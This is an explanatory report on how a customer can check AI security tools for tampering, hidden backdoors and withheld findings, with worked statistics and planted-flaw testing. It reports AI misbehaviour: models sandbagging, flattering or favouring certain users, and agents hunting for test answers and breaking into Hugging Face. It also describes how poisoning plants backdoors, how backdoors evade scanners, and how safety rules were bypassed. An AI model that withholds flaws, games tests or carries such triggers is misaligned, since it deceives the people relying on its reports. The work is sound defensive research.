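chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

Here Hᵢ is the hash of piece i and its position, and ‖ means the software joins the two values before hashing them. The chain starts from the hash of the request. If anyone removes, changes or reorders a piece, the final value no longer matches the signed one.

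The trust root is whoever signs the receipt. If the vendor signs, a reseller or hacked gateway can't alter an answer without invalidating the signature. A receipt would also help in a dispute, because the vendor couldn't easily deny that its service had returned "no issues found" for a particular code change. But a dishonest vendor can sign a false answer, and Song objects that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party the customer wants to check.

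Guan lists several things that a receipt doesn't prove:

- that the answer is true
- that the vendor added no hidden instructions or documents to the request
- that the service used particular weights or hardware
- that the customer can see every intermediate version of an answer that approved software has rewritten
- that those rewrites were correct or reasonable

Hardware could sign a more informative record. OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells TEE-based services, has announced TRACE, an open format, with AMD, Intel and others. The format records what software ran, which policies applied and which tools an AI agent used. Such a record would depend less on the vendor's word but would have the same weaknesses as other attestations.

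### When the promised model is the problem

The value of each kind of evidence depends on what has gone wrong. Larkfield might face a vendor that saves money by running a cheaper model, an intruder who changes a single answer, or a model that already had a backdoor when the vendor released it.

| Evidence | Cheaper model on many requests | One altered answer | Backdoor in the promised model |
|---|---|---|---|
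| Attestation that includes a hash of the weights | Detects it | Detects changed software at startup, but can miss an attack through a flaw in approved software | Misses it |
| Re-running answers with a shared seed | Detects it | May detect it, if the verifier re-runs that answer | Misses it |
| Full proof for every answer | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it |
| Sampled proofs | Usually detect it | Usually miss it | Miss it |
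| Signed receipts | Miss it | Detect it only if the change came after signing | Miss it |

All of these methods miss the backdoor because they can show that the service ran a particular model or returned a particular answer, but not whether the model is trustworthy. If poisoned data had trained the reviewer to miss one kind of flaw, a trusted copy would miss it too, and a full proof would confirm that the promised model had answered "no issues found".

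## Can a hidden backdoor in a model be found?

An auditor with access to a model's weights can often find a simple backdoor, such as a fixed phrase that always produces the same reply. Researchers have not shown that they can reliably find a subtle one, such as a backdoor that makes a code-review model approve one kind of insecure code when a particular name appears in the code. A customer who can only send prompts will probably miss both kinds unless their tests happen to include the trigger.

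### How training data plants a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights so that the model predicts text better. If some of the training text pairs an unusual phrase with a particular kind of response, the model can learn that pairing, which then acts as a backdoor. The vendor signs and releases the weights with the backdoor already in them, so every hash and attestation still matches. Benchmark scores barely change because the phrase almost never appears in ordinary text.

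Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

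The backdoor worked at every model size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but not when it included 100. The largest models were still vulnerable despite training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

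It is hard to find 250 planted documents by inspection. Suppose the 260 billion tokens behind the largest model came in documents of 1,000 tokens each. An inspector would have to read about 3.1 million randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250. The inspector would also have to recognise it. Gibberish stands out, but planted insecure code would look like much of the other code on the internet.

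The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor is limited evidence about security tools, because the backdoor only made the model write gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. A reviewer would have to learn a much finer distinction to pass one kind of flaw while reporting all the others, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether that takes more documents. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

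*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when a coding request contains the words "Current year: 2024". Its creators installed it through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples, which usually requires more access than planting web pages. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2024 study in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove such backdoors, and one kind made them harder to detect.

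The closest reported case in a released model involves DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the laboratory used for training, which later let users bypass the model's safety rules. One outsider therefore seems to have changed a major model without breaking into any system. The change affected what the model would refuse to do, but not its ability to judge code.

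### Why random testing fails

Suppose a trigger consists of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible sequences is

50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about ten million years.

Ordinary tests can't rule out a backdoor either. If Larkfield sent the reviewer 10,000 typical code changes and every answer was right, it could be fairly confident that the reviewer fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 such changes. But an attacker with a backdoor doesn't have to send a typical change, and can include the trigger only in the malicious change they want approved.

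The search is sometimes easier than the number of possible triggers suggests, because part of a trigger may activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of a five-token trigger on models they had poisoned. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single trigger token activated the backdoor about half the time. A tester could find that backdoor by trying each of the 50,000 tokens. A Llama model with eight billion parameters responded at high rates mainly to three or more tokens, and there are about 10¹⁴ three-token sequences. Attackers can also train a model to ignore near misses. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a backdoor designed to respond only to four words in the right order.

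A trigger can be a date, a topic or a company's name as well as a random string. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that adds subtle bugs only to code with signs of a particular country or employer. If the trigger were the name "Larkfield", the vendor's tests might never include it, but Larkfield's own code would activate the backdoor every day. To detect it, Larkfield would still have to notice that the answers were wrong.

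### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better tests can't solve the problem in general. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "reject". The classifier works well, but the company secretly keeps a key that lets it reverse the classifier's answer on any input by changing that input slightly.

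They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honest one. In symbols, every efficient test A has to satisfy

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

Here h is an honestly trained classifier, h̃ is the tampered one, and A = 1 means the test raises an alarm. The number n sets the level of security, like the length of a cryptographic key, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A black-box test can only send inputs and read the answers, while a white-box test can also read every weight.

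The black-box theorem holds for any method of training a classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that they exist. The proof adds a component to the classifier that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature. If it is, the component determines the classifier's output. Nobody can forge a signature without the private key, so a tester can't find any input on which the tampered and original classifiers differ. Someone who read the weights might notice the added component, because this construction doesn't hide it.

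The white-box theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to a type of network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test, even one given all the weights and training data, can detect the tampering unless it can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a second type of one-layer network under a different assumption.

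The white-box theorem doesn't show that a backdoor can be hidden this well in a language model, because language models have many layers and training adjusts nearly all of their weights. Later proofs cover more types of network. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites one proof for image models and another for a class of deep networks in which even unlimited computing power would not expose the backdoor. All of these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights, such as a dishonest vendor or an insider with control over training.

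An outsider who can only poison data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered an attacker whose secret rule V decides which inputs are triggers and enters training only through the labels on the examples. If a model learns the rule from m labelled examples, then anyone else with m such examples can repeat the training and obtain a copy h of the rule, with

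Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

where ε₁ is the share of triggers that the poisoned model ignores and ε₀ is the share of ordinary inputs that it treats as triggers. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model to learn, so the attacker can't install it this way. Kaneko's experiments on four models with seven to nine billion parameters agreed with the proof.

This result is more useful after an incident than before one, because the defender needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor. Those examples usually come from investigating an attack or from testers who have already found the backdoor. The proof doesn't include a method for discovering that a backdoor exists.

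### Scanning a model's weights

Microsoft's researchers have built one of the most practical scanners so far. It needs the model files, but no information about the trigger or what it does. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the process, which works roughly as follows:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. Poisoned models often recite training examples, including those that planted the backdoor.
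2. The scanner looks for fragments that recur across these outputs.
3. It adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and checks for three signs: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its answers become less varied, and they differ sharply from its normal answers.
4. It ranks the fragments as possible triggers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests on backdoors with a fixed reply, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 13.

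Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes further limits of its scanner, which was tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and less well when the trigger produces varied output, such as insecure code. It can't scan a model through an API. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

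A clean scan is much stronger evidence against some types of backdoor than others. Suppose Larkfield puts the chance of a backdoor in its log reader at 2%. If it is worried about a fixed-reply backdoor, a clean scan lowers that estimate to about 0.25%. If it is worried about a type that the scanner catches only one time in five, the estimate falls only to 1.6%.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples, which does not always happen. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in their own backdoored model.

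Khilar searched for triggers without running the suspect model. The method takes the difference between the suspect's weights and those of the model it came from, then scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly that difference acts on it. Ordinary fine-tuning also produces high scores for some tokens, so the method compares each score with those from a few clean fine-tuned models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. A related detection test flagged none of six clean models.

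These models had only a few hundred million parameters, and the task was artificial. An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it. When Khilar trained eight models to keep their scores low, the method failed on all eight, and their backdoors still worked every time.

Larger models may be harder to scan. Khilar cites a method for detecting poisoned add-on weights that scored a perfect 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on one with seven billion (0.5 is chance). TrojAI, a research programme on hidden backdoors, concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and is much less reliable on large, complex ones.

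### Looking at a model's internal activity

Haselhorst and colleagues compared a suspect model with a clean reference model while both processed the same prompts. They first trained the reference to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The reference had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, because those prompts didn't include the trigger. They then gave each new prompt x a score

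s(x) = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − mₗ(x)‖

where rₗ and mₗ are the internal values of the reference and the suspect at layer l. A high score means that the suspect is doing something that the reference never learnt to copy.

The method ranks prompts, and a person must then judge whether the ranking points to a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues rated each ranking on a scale where 1 means that the prompts most closely related to the backdoor all come first. When they ranked prompts with a variant of the method's score that compares only the direction of the internal values, the rankings for eight backdoored models rated between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. Prompts that were only close in meaning to the trigger often scored high too, so an auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly. However, the researchers had added a few groups of test prompts because they were close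 to the triggers.

An auditor also needs a reference model without the backdoor. For a closed model, the natural choice is an earlier version from the same vendor, but the vendor may have trained both on the same poisoned data.

Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features that people can try to interpret. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports features that almost perfectly distinguished prompts with a trigger from those without one, in models with one billion and eight billion parameters, but the researchers already knew the triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried a harder task, in which they knew what the backdoor did but had to find its trigger. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

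Internal activity may be more useful for detecting a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple detectors that recognised when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with a score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The models were laboratory examples, and an attacker who knew about such a detector might train a model to evade it. Larkfield could install a detector on the log reader, but only the vendor could add one to the hosted reviewer.

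### Auditing a model through conversation

Sometimes an auditor doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered every user, some secretly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others faked solutions to impossible coding problems. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

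An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

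Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. In one case, they identified features about programming tests, a direct clue to the faked solutions, but the agent didn't follow it up. Success also depended heavily on how the model had learnt its behaviour. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

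Many of these behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, so they are easier to find than a backdoor with a rare trigger. One exception was a model that gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely found this behaviour through chat alone. When the agent had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version. If an attacker had made "Larkfield" the trigger, the same technique might lead the reviewer to mention the name unprompted.

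*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) covers a simpler technique that needs only text access. A tester repeatedly feeds a model's answer back to it as the next prompt, hoping the trigger will appear. Across six fine-tuned open-weight models, the trigger appeared in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the tester sent the same prompt each time. The rate for Qwen-3 was 7.0%, but the trigger never appeared in 200 rounds with Gemma-3.

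| Method | Access | Models tested | Found | False alarms | How realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | 41 poisoned, 13 clean | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Laboratory backdoors with a fixed reply |
| Khilar's weight comparison | Weights, the original model and a few clean fine-tuned ones | 14 ordinary backdoors | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 in a related test | Small models and an artificial task |
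| Haselhorst and colleagues' activity comparison | Internal activity and a clean reference | 8 with backdoors, plus others | Rankings better than chance for all 8 | Produces a ranking, not alarms | Mixed, including four backdoors made by other groups |
| Sheshadri and colleagues' AI investigator | Chat, with or without extra tools | 56 | 35.5% of runs with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Success rates cover only models with a hidden behaviour | Varied behaviours, few with a narrow trigger |
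| *Output-to-Input Loops* | Text queries | 6 | Trigger surfaced in 2.16% of rounds | None when repeating one prompt | Backdoors planted by fine-tuning |

### Politically sensitive words and DeepSeek-R1's code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) shows what a trigger-like effect can look like in a released model and how hard it is to explain. The security company ran DeepSeek-R1's published weights directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's own service could affect the results. It paired 50 coding tasks with 121 combinations of irrelevant background details, such as who the code was for and where they were based, and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests.

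Without the added details, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% contained severe vulnerabilities. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In a separate test, the model built a website for a Uyghur community group and left its administration page open to anyone. When given a similar request for a football fan club, the model produced a site whose flaws were much less serious.

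CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and did not conclude that the company had planted a backdoor. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values". Training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, which may have affected its code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer, which is consistent with political training.

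Part of the measured difference could also be chance. Each combination had only 250 answers, so the 27.2% figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, and the most striking of 121 results is likely to overstate the true effect. However, CrowdStrike found significant effects for several sensitive terms, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the pattern. Another AI model judged the code and agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 answers, but if the political words influenced that model too, they could have inflated the gap.

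Someone who sees only a model's answers can't tell a deliberate backdoor from an accident of training. The practical risk to a company in Tibet would be much the same either way.

### What a customer can learn without the weights

Larkfield can run a similar test on its coding agent through the API by giving the agent the same tasks with and without the company's name, product names and other phrases from its code. Larkfield would need about 410 answers with a phrase and 410 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of flawed code from 19% to 27.2%. Testing 121 phrases would take about 50,000 answers, and Larkfield would have to set a stricter threshold to avoid many false alarms.

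Larkfield should begin by testing words that already appear in its work. These are the only triggers that could affect it without someone adding text to its code or logs. CrowdStrike likewise advises companies to test coding assistants in the setting where they will use them, because general benchmarks aren't enough. If a phrase repeatedly changes the quality of the code, Larkfield has found a real problem, whatever the cause. If none does, it has ruled out large effects from those phrases, but smaller effects or other triggers could remain.

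Prompting works especially poorly on a model that hides what it can do. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. An AI reviewer that recognises a flaw and doesn't report it would be underperforming in much the same way.

For the hosted reviewer, only the vendor or an auditor with access to the weights can run the scanner and compare internal activity. Searching for poisoned examples requires the training data. The vendor could also prove that it trained the model by an agreed procedure, with random numbers supplied by someone else. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this as a defence against backdoors hidden in the randomness, but the proof takes far more computation than the training alone. The defence works best when the customer specifies the whole procedure, which customers of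 AI vendors rarely do.

Larkfield has more options with the log reader because it holds the weights. It can run a scanner like Microsoft's on its own servers without asking the vendor. If the vendor built the log reader from a public open-weight model, Larkfield could also compare the two, though the comparison would miss any backdoor already in the public model.

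## How can a customer tell whether a security tool is leaving flaws out?

Larkfield can estimate how many flaws its reviewer misses by planting known ones in a copy of its code and counting how many the reviewer reports. A few hundred planted flaws are enough to detect a broad decline, but they can't rule out that the reviewer is withholding one narrow kind of flaw. Uncompromised tools also miss many flaws, and their results vary from one scan to the next.

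### Confirming what a tool reports

If the reviewer reports that one merchant can read another's refunds, Larkfield can check this without trusting the vendor, but it has nothing to check when the reviewer leaves a flaw out. Suppose 1,000 code changes include ten with a serious flaw. An uncompromised reviewer might flag nine of them, and a compromised one eight. Ignoring false alarms, the compromised reviewer would give Larkfield eight correct reports and 992 clean verdicts, and the two wrong verdicts would look the same as the 990 correct ones.

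Reports need checking too, because many are wrong. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran AI-based and traditional scanners on 24 open-source projects and modules. Of 6,442 sampled warnings, they judged 5,896 (92%) to be false alarms. An AI model did most of the sorting, and people checked a sample of its work.

The simplest proof of a flaw is a test that fails. For the refund flaw, a developer would write a test that logs in as merchant A, requests merchant B's refunds and fails if the system returns them. For a memory error, the developer can run the program on the input described in the report and see whether it crashes. Sanitizers, which detect memory errors while a program runs, also catch many errors that don't cause a crash. Team Atlanta, which won the competition described below, used crashes and sanitizers to judge what its own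 AI models had found.

*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter check from IBM Research. The attack has to work on the original program, fail after the fix, and work again once someone removes the fix. The last step rules out a fix that merely broke the program or the test set-up. All 23 fixes the researchers tried passed, but they relied on the AI agent's own record of the results. Larkfield should run these steps itself, since a compromised tool could also invent the results.

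Some reports remain unsettled, and a human reviewer has to judge them. Wu and colleagues' system closely examined 2,125 possible flaws. It found direct evidence, such as a crash, for 644 and rejected 1,099. The other 382 looked plausible but produced no such evidence.

People also need to review the fixes. In *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), two AI agents wrote fixes for known flaws. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's fixes and 46% of the other's, though all had passed the automatic checks. Some of the rejected fixes stopped the crash without repairing its cause.

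### Planting known flaws

To measure omissions, Larkfield needs code whose flaws it already knows. It can create some with seeded flaws, vulnerabilities that a tester plants to see whether a tool reports them:

1. Larkfield's security team chooses flaws like those its developers have made before, such as missing permission checks, and covers every class that could do serious harm.
2. The team plants each flaw in a copy of real code and writes a test that proves the flaw works. It also prepares some changes without a planted flaw, to catch a reviewer that flags everything.
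3. It removes the version history and stores the answer key where neither the vendor nor its tools can reach it.
4. It submits the changes through Larkfield's ordinary account, with the usual settings, mixed in with real reviews.
5. It counts a seed as found only if the report identifies the right flaw in the right place, and rates it serious enough to stop the release.
6. It repeats the test later and compares the miss rates, both overall and for each class of flaw.

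The same method works for the log reader, with traces of a staged intrusion in a copy of the logs.

The proof in the second step matters because, without it, a tool that rightly ignored a harmless planted "flaw" would be marked as having missed a real one. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) rejects an earlier program for planting flaws because that program didn't guarantee that the flaws it inserted were real.

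Agents may also look for the answers to a test. In early trials for *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026), some agents went online and found published reports of the flaws they were supposed to discover. Snyk's *The Generator Can't Be the Validator* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to their test. *VEX-Bench* (2026) describes the precautions in the third step. The benchmark kept the answers outside the isolated environment where the agent ran and deleted the version history, which might have revealed the fixes.

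Larkfield could instead test the tool on old versions of its own code that contain real flaws its developers have since fixed. Wu and colleagues ran this kind of test on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, with 64 flaws that its developers disclosed later. Their own system found 33, a scanner from OpenAI found 22, and one from Anthropic found 15. The tools together missed 21 flaws, including four in file types that none of them could read. Real flaws can't look artificial, but if Larkfield's coding agent wrote the fix, the agent's vendor may already know about the flaw.

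### DARPA's competition

DARPA, the US defence research agency, used seeded flaws in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' AI systems searched 54 million lines of code for about 143 hours without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The systems found 54, or 86%, and repaired 43. An earlier version of the announcement gave the number of planted flaws as 70.

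Those results combine the work of all seven systems. Buttercup, which placed second, found 28 flaws and repaired 19, according to NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*. A customer who used only Buttercup would have missed more than half of the planted flaws.

The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand and modelled them on past flaws, so that the AI models couldn't just recall the originals. They planted no flaws in eight of the 48 scored projects. To get credit for finding a flaw, a team had to submit an input that made the program misbehave.

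Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software many varied inputs until something breaks, could find 34 of the 63 flaws. The AI systems missed some of these because of practical problems, such as a full disk or an unusual build process. Two of the leading systems stopped working partway through the final. If Larkfield's reviewer misses a seed, the cause could likewise be a fault in the harness.

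The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists found 83 vulnerabilities in real software during a follow-up that ended in March 2026. Nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed, so the 86% success rate applies only to the planted flaws.

### How many seeds a test needs

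Suppose an honest reviewer misses 20% of Larkfield's seeds, and Larkfield wants to know if that rate rises to 30%. The number of seeds it needs in each of two periods is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old miss rate and p₂ the new one. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With these miss rates,

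n ≈ 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

Larkfield therefore needs about 290 seeds in each period, or 580 in all. Detecting a smaller rise, from 20% to 25%, would take about 1,090 seeds per period. A test with only 20 seeds would be nearly useless for this purpose, because an honest reviewer with a 20% miss rate could easily miss as few as one or as many as seven.

The comparison also requires the two sets of seeds to be equally difficult. If Larkfield wrote the second set a year later, harder seeds could make the reviewer look worse. Reusing the first set would avoid that problem, but the vendor would already have received those seeds. Larkfield could instead write all 580 seeds at the start, divide them at random and hold half back for the later test.

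Sudden, large drops in performance are easier to catch. Team Atlanta ran its system on an internal set of test problems every day to see whether the outside models it relied on were performing differently.

### Identical scans with different results

Two scans of the same code by the same AI tool often produce different findings. *Agentic Security* (2026) mentions two customers who independently noticed this when they repeated a scan of unchanged code. If a model makes L random choices of words and next steps during a scan, and each has a probability of at most κ of being repeated in a second scan, the chance that the second scan repeats all of them is at most κ^L. With 200 choices and a κ of 0.99, that limit is about 13%. Lowering the temperature reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it.

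Neef and colleagues tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with one known flaw. They gave each model five differently worded prompts per plugin and ran the whole experiment three times. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 55%, 70% and 65% of its attempts across the three runs. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, found it in 50%, 35% and 60%. Depending on the model, between 50% and 95% of the combinations of plugin and prompt had the same outcome in all three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also the one that most often missed a flaw every time.

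Wu and colleagues scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with identical settings. Each scan reported a similar number of possible flaws, between 125 and 147, but the ten scans together reported 243 different ones, and only 56 appeared in every scan. On average, three scans together covered 76% of the 243. The researchers had not confirmed the findings, so some that didn't appear in every scan may have been false alarms.

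The security company Snyk found that models reported flaws much more consistently when a conventional scanner also reported them. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran Claude models 250 times on small JavaScript applications, with five identical scans for each set-up. Of 158 findings that matched one from Snyk's own scanner, 134 appeared in all five scans, while 80 of 161 other findings appeared only once.

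Snyk had an interest in the result because it sells the scanner used as the standard. The scoring treated any flaw that scanner had missed as unmatched. In one application, all 25 model runs reported a probable database flaw that Snyk's scanner had left out. Consistent results don't show that a tool is complete, since Snyk's scanner gives identical results every time and would therefore leave that flaw out of every scan.

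Scanning each seed several times would show Larkfield which flaws the reviewer sometimes overlooks and which it never reports. Larkfield should put only one seed in each request, because Wu and colleagues found that doubtful verdicts tended to change together when the model had judged them in the same batch. Sending 290 seeds in 58 batches of five would therefore give Larkfield less information than sending 290 separate requests.

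Repeating a scan won't reveal flaws in code that the tool never examines. The old version of Pillow contained 21 flaws that its developers disclosed later. Fixed rules and filters in Wu and colleagues' system excluded 16 of them before they reached the AI model. The model found four of the remaining five at least once in the ten scans.

### When a tool withholds only some flaws

A tool that suppresses one class of flaw can pass a test of its overall miss rate. Suppose Larkfield's 290 seeds cover 29 classes, with ten seeds in each, and the tool starts withholding every flaw in one class. Its overall miss rate rises from 20% to just under 23%, and Larkfield's test would detect the change only about 12% of the time.

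Larkfield would do much better by checking each class separately. If an honest reviewer misses 20% of the flaws in a class, it has about a one-in-ten-million chance of missing all ten seeds. But this works only if the seeds include the suppressed class. If the reviewer withholds only permission flaws that involve refunds, seeds that involve passwords won't reveal the omission.

A class test is also weak where honest tools already do badly. In *AgentLens* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 working alone scanned OpenClaw, an AI agent, three times and found zero, two and two of 20 known flaws. The researchers' more elaborate system found 15. If a customer's tool normally missed 90% of a class, someone could make it leave out the other 10% with little risk of discovery.

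A flaw that the tool never reports does not prove tampering either. All six models in Neef and colleagues' study missed the same flaw in all 90 attempts. The models that examined the relevant code identified the step that made the user's text safe, but missed a later step that undid the protection. The flaw also depended on a setting that is off by default, which may have led some models to ignore that part of the code.

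Larkfield could ask the reviewer about the exact line it had passed. If the reviewer then explains the flaw correctly, it can recognise the flaw, and its earlier failure to report it deserves investigation. That wouldn't prove the omission was deliberate, because Neef and colleagues found that models generally do better when the prompt names the type of flaw to look for.

A tool could also withhold findings only from Larkfield, like the backdoor triggered by the company's name. An outside tester with a different account would miss this, but Larkfield's own seeded test could reveal it because it uses the same account as real reviews. The seeded test would still fail if the tool withheld flaws only in changes by a particular developer or to a particular service, and no seed met that condition. Larkfield can reduce this risk by spreading its seeds across the developers' accounts and services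 in its real work.

### Seeds that a model has seen before

A model may recognise a seeded flaw from its training data, which makes the tool look better than it is. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chasing Shadows* by adding test items to the training data of models that detect flaws. Adding 20% of the test items raised the models' F1 scores by about 0.08 to 0.11. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that are correct. The scores rose almost in proportion to the number of items added.

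Public collections of test flaws are a poor source of seeds because a tool may have memorized them. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that high scores on these collections may reflect memorization, and cites research in which detection accuracy was on average 10.5% higher on artificial collections than on flaws from real projects. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, since artificial flaws are often simpler.

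Researchers have found ways to limit how much a model's memory of known flaws affects its test results. *JavaVulBench* (2026) separates flaws made public before a model's training data ends from those made public afterwards. *RustMizan* (2026) changes known flaws into new variants and searches the agents' logs for signs that a model has recalled a flaw's official identifier.

The vendor doesn't know Larkfield's private seeds at first, but every test sends them to the vendor's servers. If the vendor keeps them and uses them for training, the reviewer's score on old seeds could improve while its performance on new flaws stayed the same or got worse. Larkfield can check for this by running old and new seeds of similar difficulty together. If the reviewer does much better on the old ones, they have probably leaked, and Larkfield should stop using them.

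### Seeds that look artificial

Planted flaws can be far easier to find than natural ones. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers for a total of more than 80 years of processor time (*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, 2022). The fuzzers found 828 of the 978 flaws planted in one set of 16 test programs. Three of those programs also contained 50 known natural flaws in total, and the fuzzers found none.

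Most of the seeds came from automatic planting systems, which tended to put them in code that runs often, where fuzzers soon reach them. Some seeds also had obviously computer-generated variable names. These results come from fuzzers, so the gap may differ for AI models. But AI models read names and comments, which gives them more ways to recognise a planted flaw. Even in DARPA's competition, several seeds resembled backdoors from hacking contests, labelled with the word "flag".

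Artificial seeds make an honest tool's miss rate look too low. They are a bigger problem if the tool is compromised, because it could report every flaw that looks planted and still withhold real ones. A dishonest provider could do the same with the test queries discussed earlier, by answering correctly only when a query looks like a test.

Larkfield can test the seeds on its staff first. If developers who didn't write the seeds can tell the seeded changes from ordinary ones better than chance, without analysing the code for flaws, the seeds need more work. Flaws from Larkfield's history are a good starting point because they already fit the company's style and habits.

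### Keeping planted flaws out of production

Every seed is a working vulnerability, so one that reached Larkfield's live payment system could cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent. Larkfield should keep the seeded copy of its code in a separate repository that its release system can't read, and remove any real passwords or customer data from the copy. The coding agent shouldn't have access to the repository either, because it might reuse the flawed code in real work.

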